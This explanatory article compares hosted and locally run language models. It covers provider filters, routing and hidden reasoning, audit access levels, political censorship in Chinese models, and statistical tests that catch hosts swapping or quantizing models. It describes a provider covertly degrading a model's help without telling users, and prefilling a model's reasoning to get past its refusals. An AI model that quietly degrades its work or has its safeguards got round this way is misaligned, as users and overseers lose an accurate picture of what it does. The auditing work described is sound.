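# What running AI models locally reveals that hosted services hide

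## What a hosted service puts between the user and the model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions) that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Most people use a hosted service such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, where the provider keeps the weights on its own servers and customers reach the model through an app or a programming interface (API). Some developers publish weights for anyone to download, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and, for some of its models, OpenAI. Users can run these open-weight models locally, meaning on hardware they control, whether owned or rented.

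A customer of a hosted service who wants to know how a model behaves can observe only the whole system it is part of, whereas someone with the weights can observe the model by itself.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a biology student asks a hosted model how a flu virus attaches to human cells. Anthropic and OpenAI each document some of the steps that such a question goes through.

A user's request first passes through an input filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the company's safety classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect restricted biology requests and harmful outputs. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks also cover memory, files and web search results, so material the user never typed can trigger them. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) calls the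 checks deliberately conservative, and they do catch harmless questions. On the API, a blocked request returns a normal, successful response with the stop reason "refusal" and a policy category where one applies, even though the large model may not have written anything.

The next layer is the system prompt, text that the provider places before the conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's apps start every conversation with one to supply recent information and encourage certain behaviors. The API doesn't use these prompts, so the same model can answer the same question differently in the app and through the API. Anthropic publishes one version, which some chats use when web search is off, but not the versions used when web search is on.

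The service also decides which model answers. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sends sensitive parts of a conversation, such as signs of acute distress, to a different model in real time. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that this happens message by message and that ChatGPT names the active model when asked (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2025). At Anthropic, if a classifier flags the student's question, the service can send it to a less capable model, and the app displays a notice when this happens. In the API, customers must switch the feature on, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* notes that the company does not publish the default routing for each model. After a fallback, later turns of the same conversation can go straight to the substitute for about an hour.

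A hosted model can change even when its name stays the same. In February 2026 OpenAI changed the tone and style of GPT-5.2 Instant without renaming it, so a user who had measured its tone in ChatGPT in January could not repeat the measurement on the same model in March. The default model can also differ between customers. During a rollout that October, OpenAI warned in its *ChatGPT release notes* that some subscribers might see GPT-6.1 Terra instead of GPT-6.1 Sol in the default preset.

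The system prompt, the question and any earlier replies now have to become a single input, because a model has no separate channel for the provider's instructions and the user's words. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models, explains that software converts a chat into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with control tokens marking who is speaking. The format differs even between Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which were both fine-tuned (trained further on chosen examples) from the same base model. Using the wrong control tokens makes performance drastically worse. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the model's turn, the model may continue the student's question instead of answering it.

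The model then generates text one token at a time. It computes intermediate numbers, called activations, from the sequence layer by layer and ends with a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The student sees only the tokens that were drawn, not the other likely candidates.

Many models write out their reasoning, by this same process, before they answer. Hosted services often return only a summary of that text. Anthropic also blocks prompts that ask Claude to repeat its reasoning word for word, though users may still ask it to explain its answer. The company classifies the blocked requests as distillation, the practice of training a smaller model on a larger model's outputs.

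An output filter checks the reply as the model generates it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that can stop a response partway. If the customer has set up a fallback model and is streaming the text, the fallback model continues from the partial text. The reply then contains text from two models, with a marker in the data where the second one takes over. If the customer is not streaming, they never receive the interrupted text, and the fallback model starts the reply from the beginning.

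The student receives a few paragraphs, which may show no trace of the steps before them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) that the service would weaken the model's help with frontier AI development without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduced the passage. The methods included rewriting the prompt, adding steering vectors (patterns that push the activations in a chosen direction) and light fine-tuning. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company apologized a day after the release and said it would make the safeguard visible. In the revised system card, Anthropic replaced the hidden methods with a block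 or a switch to another model, with notice to the user. Critics had learned of the practice from a paragraph in a 319-page document, not from the model's replies.

### What changes when the weights run locally

| Step | With the weights on one's own machine |
|---|---|
| Input filter | Gone, unless the user installs one |
| System prompt | The user writes it, edits it or leaves it out |
| Choice of model | One set of files, which changes only when the user replaces it |
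| Chat formatting | A template that the user can read and alter |
| Token generation | The user sets the rule for drawing tokens and can record every probability |
| Reasoning | Appears in full |
| Output filter | Gone, unless the user installs one |
| Text returned | Everything the model generated |

The *gpt-oss model card*, which covers the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025, warns that some users will need to add their own safeguards to match the protections built into OpenAI's hosted products. It also notes that OpenAI cannot revoke access once the weights are released.

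A local copy keeps whatever training put into the weights, including a tendency to decline certain requests. The main gain for an observer is that a refusal has fewer possible causes. A hosted service might decline the student's question because of a classifier, the system prompt, a substitute model or the model the student selected. If a local copy with no added filter declines it, the cause is in the weights or in the text that the user's own software gave the model.

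The software that runs a local model also makes choices for the user. Programs such as Ollama, a popular tool for downloading and running models, apply the chat format automatically, and OpenAI warns that the gpt-oss models do not work correctly without theirs. The template that sets this format can also change what the model does. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* gives an example that places an empty reasoning block at the start of the model's turn, as if the reasoning were already over. Someone who never opened the template might conclude that the model does not reason. But local users can check the template, because it is published on the model's public page.

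### Blocking, withholding and forbidding

A hosted service can hide a model's behavior in three ways. It can block an answer that the model wrote or would have written. It can withhold a record of how the model produced an answer, such as the reasoning text or the token probabilities. It can also bar customers from changing conditions inside the system and observing the effects.

Prefilling is the simplest intervention. The user writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. With Hugging Face's software, a local user can prefill the answer or, in many reasoning models, the reasoning. Editing activations during generation is more invasive.

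The three differ in what a determined customer can still find out. Rewording a question sometimes gets around a block, but it can't recover token probabilities that the service never reports. When a service forbids interventions, collecting more replies doesn't settle questions of cause. For example, counting refusals doesn't reveal which internal pattern produces them. Real safeguards often combine these restrictions. The original Fable 5 measure degraded an output and also withheld the fact that it had done so.

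### Levels of access

Researchers who audit AI systems have a vocabulary for who can see what. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, gave it the form that later work still builds on. They distinguish four kinds of access:

- **Black-box:** the auditor designs inputs, sends them and analyzes the outputs.
- **Grey-box:** the auditor also gets a limited view inside, for instance token probabilities or some activations.
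- **White-box:** the auditor has the whole model, with its weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change to a number inside the model would change the result), and can fine-tune it.
- **Outside-the-box:** the auditor gets information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

When the paper appeared, outside audits of the leading proprietary models had been mostly black-box, as far as the public knew, and the paper is best read as an argument that such audits are not enough. It argues that a tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot study the filters separately from the rest of the system, which is the situation with a hosted service. It also argues that a finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists but not that it is absent. Casper and colleagues illustrate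 this with sycophancy, the tendency to pander to a user's views. Black-box testers can only collect replies to conservative and liberal users and look for pandering. With white-box access, they could train a classifier on the model's internal representations. If the classifier could not tell the two groups apart, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its answers to users' politics. How much more auditors find in practice with white-box access is an empirical question that this argument does not settle.

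Sampling access falls in the wide grey range between black-box and white-box access. A user with sampling access controls the exact text that the model continues and how the software draws each token, and can see the probabilities. Casper and colleagues place "de facto white-box" access near the white-box end. It lets auditors run any computations they like through a controlled interface but doesn't let them copy the weights.

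Authors use these terms differently enough to cause misreadings. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data as part of white-box access, and its grey-box investigator has deployment logs and system prompts but no model internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) keeps outside-the-box access separate but moves custom fine-tuning into it. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, including Casper, treat access to the model, information about it and time to test it as separate quantities. They combine model access and information into three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. Separating the quantities is useful here because someone who downloads open weights has the whole model and unlimited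 time to test it, but often very little information about it.

By the 2024 definitions, open weights usually give white-box access without outside-the-box access. A few developers also publish their training data, as the Allen Institute for AI does with its OLMo models, but most do not. Someone who finds a bias in a downloaded model can look for it in the activations and may manage to suppress it, but without the training data they cannot look up which documents it came from. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found previously overlooked hateful, sexual and child-abuse material in widely used training sets. Those auditors had the data itself, and the weights of a model trained on it would not have given them a list of its contents.

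### The model at home is often a different model

A more mundane reason for care with local observations is that many people who say they run a famous large model at home are running something else under its name.

The full version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, has 671 billion weights. On Ollama, which lists 69 million downloads of the model across all versions, a user who requests "deepseek-r1" without specifying a version gets a 5.2-gigabyte file with 8 billion weights. This is a distilled model: DeepSeek took a smaller existing model from Alibaba's Qwen family and fine-tuned it on reasoning text generated by R1. It writes out its reasoning as R1 does, but its earlier training, and any knowledge and habits that remain from it, came from Alibaba.

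The default file is also quantized, which means that it stores each weight at lower numerical precision to save memory, and this can change the model's behavior. The full version on the same page is quantized too, at about 4.8 bits per weight, while developers more commonly publish weights at 8 or 16. It still takes up 404 gigabytes, which few home computers could hold.

A model's name can also refer to different models over time when it is run locally. Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-0528*, noticed that the Ollama command for the 8-billion-weight version had fetched a model built on Meta's Llama one week and one built on Qwen the next. He then asked a higher-precision copy of the Qwen version, on his laptop, to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and got a jumble of ovals and rectangles. The full R1, which he used through DeepSeek's API because he lacked the hardware to run it, drew a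 recognizable bicycle and a white bird with a long orange beak. This comparison used one prompt, and the two runs differed in underlying model, size and host, so it cannot show which difference mattered. But if someone reports that "DeepSeek-R1" refused a question at home, the first thing to ask is which exact file they ran. A result from the 8-billion-weight Qwen version is evidence about a Qwen model trained on R1's writing, and it would have to be repeated on the full weights to be evidence about R1 itself.

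## Telling the model's own behavior from the service's filters: political censorship in Chinese models

Once testers know which file they are running, they can ask the local copy and the hosted service the same question and compare the answers to work out where a refusal comes from. Political questions about China suit this method well because Chinese law requires AI services to restrict political content, and several Chinese developers also publish their models' weights.

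The main regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on August 15, 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains that it forbids content that incites subversion or separatism and requires many providers to complete a security assessment before launching a public service. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) found no provision specifically about publishing weights. In principle, then, a developer might comply by filtering its own service and leaving the weights alone, and outsiders can test whether developers do this.

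### One question in four places

A tester can reach an open-weight model through the developer's app, the developer's API, a third-party host or a local copy. A third-party host is another company that runs the published weights on its own servers, which avoids the developer's filters but lets the host add its own.

| Developer's app | Developer's API | Third-party host | Local copy | Likely source of the refusal |
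|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Answers | Answers | Answers | The app's filter or system prompt |
| Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Answers | A filter on the developer's servers, or a hosted version that differs from the published one |
| Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | The weights, perhaps with filters on top |
| Answers | Answers | Refuses | Answers | The host's filter or system prompt, or a different file |
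| Answers | Answers | Answers | Refuses | The local file or its chat template |

If the weights alone produce a refusal, the app will refuse with or without a filter, so the third row can't rule out a filter.

Results also vary by chance, because the software draws tokens at random. If a model refuses a question half the time, one try in the app and one try on an identical local copy will give different results half the time. Testers therefore have to repeat each question. Pan and Xu asked theirs in up to 100 separate conversations per model.

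ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, made an early comparison of this kind. It asked four Chinese chatbots the same political questions on Hugging Face and on their Chinese platforms, where the regulator's rules apply more strictly.

### DeepSeek-R1: the app and the weights

In late January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store, and many people outside China encountered Chinese censorship for the first time. Fortune (2025) reported that the app would write whole paragraphs on a sensitive subject and then replace them.

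A deletion like this points to a filter even if the tester never accesses the model another way. The model had already written the text, so something that checked it afterward must have removed it. The deleted answers showed only that the model would discuss those particular subjects, but many users concluded that the censorship existed only in the app and that a downloaded copy would be free of it. When the app refused a question immediately, users couldn't tell whether the model or a filter was responsible.

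The small distilled versions, which are built on Qwen or Llama models, probably encouraged the belief. They were the versions most people could run at home, and Fortune noted that they censored less consistently.

Journalists soon challenged the idea. TechCrunch's report, which Kowatek reposted as *No, DeepSeek isn't uncensored if you run it locally*, described a Wired investigation that found censorship in both the application and the training. When Wired ran the model locally, its reasoning included an instruction to "avoid mentioning" events like the Cultural Revolution and focus on the "positive" aspects of the Chinese Communist Party. The local copy had no app filter, so the instruction must have come from the weights or from text that Wired's software supplied.

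TechCrunch also ran a quick check and saw clear censorship. It called the model "locally run" but reached it through Groq, a company that hosts open-weight models, so this was a test of third-party hosting. The check rules out DeepSeek's app as the cause, but not Groq's settings, and the result depends on which of the DeepSeek files Groq was serving.

The app's filters may still have been important. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) looked for such filters directly in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. In March 2025 they tested DeepSeek, Baidu-Chat, Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao and Moonshot AI's Kimi with 80 sensitive queries, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and ran every query five times on each service. They also intercepted and decrypted the traffic between the browser and the provider's servers,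 so they could see data that the page never displayed.

The researchers found blocking at three stages: when the question arrived, when the service searched the web and when the model replied. In every service except Baidu-Chat, blocks on questions were very consistent from one run to the next. Blocks on replies were much less consistent. Some services sent the browser a nearly complete reply, or a list of search references, that it didn't display. The researchers captured this suppressed text, which is better evidence of a filter than a comparison of refusal rates.

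DeepSeek's app was still deleting answers in November 2026. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) describes asking it in Spanish whether Weibo and other Chinese platforms remove feminist posts or accounts. The app showed the model's reasoning as it worked through 29 search results, opened five pages and began a summary. Soon afterward, a one-line apology replaced all of it. This was one question in a single night's test, so it is weak evidence of how often the app deletes answers.

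### What R1dacted found in the weights

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of R1's own censorship. In the paper, "local censorship" means refusals specific to one developer's models, not censorship in models run locally. "Global" refusals are those that nearly all models share, such as declining to help with a weapon.

The distinction shaped their question set. The one relevant existing set they found had 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them. Many of the prompts were harmful in the ordinary sense, so a Chinese model's refusal to answer them would not have shown political censorship.

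The researchers therefore built their own set of questions. They derived 96 categories from material collected by the bilingual news organization China Digital Times, including 1,965 articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They then took questions on these subjects from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write others. They dropped any question that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as unsafe, asked R1 the rest and kept the ones it censored. This left about 10,030 questions in English.

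R1's censored replies were unusual because their reasoning was empty. R1 followed it with a stock statement favorable to China in 97.3% of cases and an explicit refusal in the other 2.7%. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 replied that Taiwan had always been part of China and did not mention the movement's origins.

The researchers then put the same questions to other models, and to R1 in translation.

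| Model | Language | Share of the 10,030 questions censored |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | English | 100% (by construction) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chinese | 99.57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Korean | 81.34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Farsi | 61.16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | English | 13.4% |
| Six distilled versions of R1 | English | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B | English | 0.13% (clear refusals) |

The first row is 100% by construction, since the set contains only questions that R1 had already censored. For the same reason, any other model was likely to score lower than R1. To estimate how widespread R1's censorship was, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories, without selecting them by R1's response. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90% of questions in 86 categories. The lowest rate was 66.67%, for questions about the Great Leap Forward, the campaign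 that led to a famine under Mao.

The result for the six distilled versions explains much of the confusion in January 2025. The version that censored the most questions censored only about 30 of the 10,030. The way the questions were selected can't alone explain so large a gap between R1 and the distilled versions, because R1 censored nearly all the same questions again in Chinese.

But distillation can also transfer censorship. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored replies about Taiwan. With 30 of these replies, the model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed. It also began to censor other Chinese political subjects. DeepSeek's distilled versions were therefore mostly uncensored because of the examples they were trained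 on, and different examples could have made them censor too.

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, comes closest to the second row of the table of routes. It clearly refused only 13 of the questions when the researchers ran the downloadable version. They report that Alibaba's web chat was far stricter with the same model, but give no rate for it. Most of the censorship that web chat users encountered with QwQ seems to have come from the service, whereas with R1 much of it was in the weights.

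The censorship in R1's weights also depended on the task. When the researchers asked R1 to summarize or translate the deleted articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, they saw no sign of censorship. A tester who used only these tasks would have concluded that R1 was uncensored.

### From DeepSeek to newer Qwen models

Pan and Xu compared models from a wider range of developers. In a study published in PNAS Nexus in February 2026, they asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered events censored on social media, cases from Human Rights Watch reports and subjects of Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked.

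When the researchers asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60.23% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive questions, which counts against the explanation that the Chinese models were simply weaker.

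Pan and Xu reached the models through APIs, where a filter and a model's own training can produce similar replies, so their study doesn't show which one caused the refusals. For example, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and they suggest this may have been because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao. A crude keyword filter could cause such a mistake, but so could training that made the model too cautious. Asking a local copy the same question would help show which was responsible.

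They also note that app users may encounter more censorship than the study measured. In manual tests they saw services shut down and delete whole conversations, and they mention that repeated blocked queries can lead to account suspension, neither of which can happen with a local copy.

SpeechMap, a public project that tests which subjects AI models will discuss, examined Qwen3 in May 2025. According to the anoni.net community's account, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models broadly censored criticism of China, most thoroughly in Chinese, but also in English and, less consistently, in Finnish. SpeechMap tested the commercial Qwen-Max through an API and got an unusually high number of errors, which it took as a sign of an additional filter.

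That interpretation is plausible, because a model that declines a question still returns text, whereas an error suggests something else stopped the request. But overloaded servers also return errors, so the evidence is only strong if the errors cluster on sensitive questions. Qwen-Max is also a different model from the open-weight ones, so this was not a comparison of the same model accessed in two ways.

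In October 2026, Interpretic AI, a company that publishes modified versions of Qwen, tested Qwen3.8-27B for censorship. The anoni.net community reports that Interpretic used Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese and had another language model judge the answers. Interpretic classed 113 questions as politically sensitive, and the judge marked the answers to 98 of them (86.7%) as censored. When Interpretic edited the model's weights and repeated the test, the number fell to 4 (3.5%).

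This design compares two versions of the weights instead of comparing routes. If only the weights changed between the two runs, the edit must have caused the drop, so the original censorship must have depended on the weights. An outsider can't make this comparison on a hosted service. But Interpretic describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and has published neither a paper nor code. By November 1, the anoni.net community had found no independent replication.

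### Other reasons for a difference

Every comparison above assumes that nothing else changed between the two tests. Often something did.

The most obvious confounder is the language of the questions. China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media and public discourse, analyzed SpeechMap's results for 50 sensitive questions in English, Chinese and Finnish. In Chinese, the share of complete answers fell from 52% for DeepSeek-V3 to 30% for the original R1 and 2% for the May 2025 update, R1-0528, but in English the update was slightly more open than the original R1. A tester who asked the app in Chinese and a local copy in English might therefore mistake the effect of language for the effect of a filter.

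Models don't always refuse or evade more in Chinese than in English. Willison (2024) described an analysis by Leonard Lin in which Alibaba's Qwen2 refused far less often in Chinese than in English, and rewording a question about Taiwan changed the answer. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* reports that when China Media Project asked Qwen whether negative foreign opinion of China was a security risk, the English answers were more evasive than the Chinese or Danish ones.

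A difference between languages does not prove deliberate censorship either. In an early test by SpeechMap's developer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also less likely to answer questions asked in Chinese (TechCrunch, reposted by BusinessGhana). Researchers who compared answers in the two languages found that Claude Sonnet's Chinese answer was more favorable to Chinese leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time (Fortune, 2026). After they trained a model further on 64,000 examples of state-scripted text, it described China as democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy. Ordinary training data that contains a lot of state media could have a similar effect without the developer intending it.

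Hosts can also change how a model behaves. Naseh and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 through Microsoft's Azure, so their 13.4% would include the effects of any filter or system prompt that Azure applied. The chat template might also matter a great deal for R1, whose censored replies skip the reasoning. Supplying the first words of that reasoning usually restored a full answer, so a host whose template opens the reasoning automatically could make the same weights look much less censored. This might help explain why China Media Project saw the original R1 explore sensitive questions at length while Naseh and colleagues got stock statements, although the two groups also used different questions.

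The graders also differ, so the headline rates are hard to compare. Pan and Xu counted a reply as a refusal if it was under 100 characters and contained words such as "sorry" or "I cannot". That rule agreed with human and AI judgments more than 90% of the time on their data, but it would not count a long patriotic statement that avoids the question. Most of R1's censored replies in the *R1dacted* study were of this kind, and SpeechMap's AI grader has a separate "evasive" category for them. DeepSeek's 36% and Qwen3.8's 86.7% therefore don't show that Qwen censors more. Interpretic doesn't name its grader or report whether anyone checked its decisions by hand. It also divides the questions slightly differently. Pan and Xu class 30 of the 145 as less sensitive, which would leave 115, but Interpretic has 113.

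Interpretic benefits if the original model looks heavily censored and its own version does not. The same caution applies to *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), a code security study by Hirundo, which also releases modified Qwen models. The numbers may still be right. Anyone with suitable hardware can check Interpretic's result independently by downloading both versions of Qwen3.8-27B, running the 145 published questions and choosing a different grader.

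Even a perfect count of refusals would miss false answers, because it records only whether the model answered. Pan and Xu found that about 22% of DeepSeek's answers in Chinese were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models they assessed. One Chinese model identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

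Removing the censorship doesn't guarantee accuracy. The AI company Perplexity trained R1 further on 40,000 prompts to produce R1-1776, and Naseh and colleagues found no censored replies when they put their questions to it through Perplexity's API. They then compared its answers to 600 of the questions with the answers the original R1 had given when they got it to reason first. OpenAI's o3 judged the original R1's answer more accurate 62.5% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 58.17% of the time. Both judges were language models, so the percentages are rough. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

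A single false answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the correct information or may have learned not to give it. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 models frequently produced falsehoods about Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answered the same kinds of questions correctly. Asking many times can help a tester determine whether the model has the information.

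## Checking whether a hosted service runs the model it names

The comparisons in the last section that used third-party hosts assumed that each host ran the model it named. When a model's weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can test this by running a copy and comparing its replies with the host's.

Most users of the largest open-weight models depend on hosted services. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites the deployment guide for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which gives 16 data-center GPUs as the smallest setup for a standard version. A customer who rents access instead gets back text and a model name that the host fills in.

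A host might save money by covertly quantizing the weights or running a smaller or older model than the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this model substitution. A host might also run the right weights with the wrong settings by mistake. Whatever the cause, the choice of host can change a research result. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the same DeepSeek model missed 61% of the items planted for it to find when Baidu hosted it, and 42% when Novita did.

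### Is the difference larger than chance?

Suppose a tester sends the same multiple-choice question 200 times to a local copy of a model and 200 times to an endpoint (one model as offered by one provider). The local copy answers "A" 140 times (70%) and the endpoint 110 times (55%). Even two identical copies would rarely give the same counts, so the tester needs to know how often identical copies would differ by 15 percentage points or more.

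If the two sources are the same model, the best estimate of how often it answers "A" comes from pooling the replies: 250 out of 400, or 62.5%. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance gap between the two samples, is then

√(0.625 × 0.375 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.048

The observed gap of 0.15 is about 3.1 standard errors. Identical sources would produce a gap at least this large about once in 500 tests (p ≈ 0.002). With only 20 replies from each source, the same percentages would give a gap of about 1 standard error (p ≈ 0.33), which is almost no evidence of a difference.

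A low p-value doesn't show why the sources differ, and it isn't the probability that the host is honest. Someone who tests 500 honest endpoints should expect about one result this extreme.

Most replies are much longer than one letter, and two long replies are almost never identical. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, which is the starting point for most later work, therefore measure how similar the replies are. They take pairs of replies to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token or character. They then compute a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

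MMD = average match within the local copy's replies + average match within the endpoint's replies − 2 × average match between the two sets

If both sources are the same model, replies match across the sets as often as within each set, and the terms cancel out. In the example above, if all the remaining replies were "B", the three averages are 0.58, 0.505 and 0.52, which gives an MMD of 0.045.

To get a p-value, the tester can pool all the replies, split them at random into two new sets and compute the MMD again, repeating this 1,000 times. If only two splits give an MMD at least as large as the original, p is about 0.002.

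Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, it detected quantization or watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) with a median success rate of 77.4%. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, a difference few users would notice.

### Eleven of 31 Llama endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, offered by nine companies. They compared each endpoint's replies with those from the weights Meta had published on Hugging Face. Because 16-bit weights are common and accepted, an endpoint failed only if its replies differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions.

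Eleven endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. At the test's threshold, an endpoint running the model it names would fail about 1% of the time, so chance can't explain 11 failures out of 31.

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. This doesn't show that Perplexity had swapped the model. Its replies were less varied than the reference copy's, which a lower temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens) could also explain. The researchers requested a temperature of 1 but couldn't check that Perplexity applied it.

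One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication. Together had disclosed that it quantized models, so a pass doesn't prove that an endpoint runs unmodified weights.

### Detecting quantization and partial swaps

Simpler checks work badly. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell a model's replies from those of its 8-bit quantized version, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking the model what it is reveals its family and developer at best, and a system prompt can make it claim to be another model. A dishonest host can also send only some requests to a cheaper model, and the fewer it sends, the less likely the MMD test is to detect the swap.

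A tester who has the model's weights can use a local copy to calculate how likely that copy was to write each token of the endpoint's reply. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the endpoint once and to the local copy 100 times. They score every reply by how highly the local copy ranked its tokens, then see where the endpoint's reply falls among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, the endpoint's reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the order, so over many prompts its positions should be evenly spread. The test works with ordinary user questions, which makes it harder for a host to recognize.

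Zhu and colleagues found clear deviations in Llama-3.2-3B as served by Nebius and Novita, and the MMD test gave the same result. But their method mostly failed to detect 8-bit quantization.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a more sensitive test that replays the random choices made in picking tokens. Sampling software draws tokens using a random number generator, which produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. A tester who knows the seed can run the endpoint's reply through a local copy of the model and check, at each position, whether those numbers would have selected the same token. More than 98% of tokens matched when the provider ran the model correctly. The method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

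Reproducing a host's sampled output on a local copy of the model requires the host to accept a seed and reveal how it draws tokens. If it doesn't, the tester can set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose its most likely token. That would expose an honest mistake, but a dishonest host could evade the test by running the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

### Developers who check their own vendors

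Moonshot AI publishes tools for checking how other companies run its models. The first, the K2 Vendor Verifier, focuses on tool calls, the requests a model makes to use other software such as a search engine. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the verifier sends a fixed set of prompts to a vendor and checks whether the model calls a tool in the same cases as on Moonshot's API and formats the calls correctly. In Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* results for November 15, 2025, K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's API and 1,703 on Fireworks. Every call was correctly formatted on both, so a customer who looked at individual calls would have seen nothing wrong.

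After the release of K2 Thinking, users also reported strange benchmark scores. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of these cases to wrong sampling settings, but Moonshot also found widespread differences between its own API and those of other providers. Its newer Kimi Vendor Verifier, released with Kimi K2.6, adds tests of image understanding, long mathematical answers and programming. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. These tests measure whether a service works properly, which may matter more to a customer than whether it runs the exact published weights. Their weakness is that Moonshot compares vendors with its own API, which competes with them for customers. An outsider with enough hardware could run the published weights as the reference instead.

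Wu and colleagues at Tencent also used a developer's API as the reference. They collected 600 one-token replies from each of six third-party services that offered a DeepSeek model. All six differed from DeepSeek's API (p = 0.00035 for each, after correction for multiple tests), while a second sample from DeepSeek's own API did not (p = 0.515). About a third of the Llama endpoints failed in the 2024 study, but the two studies used different models, tests and references, so comparing them doesn't show whether hosts have become less faithful. The size of a service's deviation had little detectable relation to its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

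### Harmless differences and faulty references

The same weights don't always produce the same text. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. That order can depend on the type of GPU and on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can switch which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then differs too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen3 model, always choosing its most likely token, produced 80 different replies across 1,000 runs of the same prompt.

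Testers therefore need to measure how much genuine copies of the same model differ from each other. Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two types of GPU and found no significant difference with any of their three tests. They compared only two types, but the result suggests that hardware alone is unlikely to explain the deviations they saw at Nebius and Novita.

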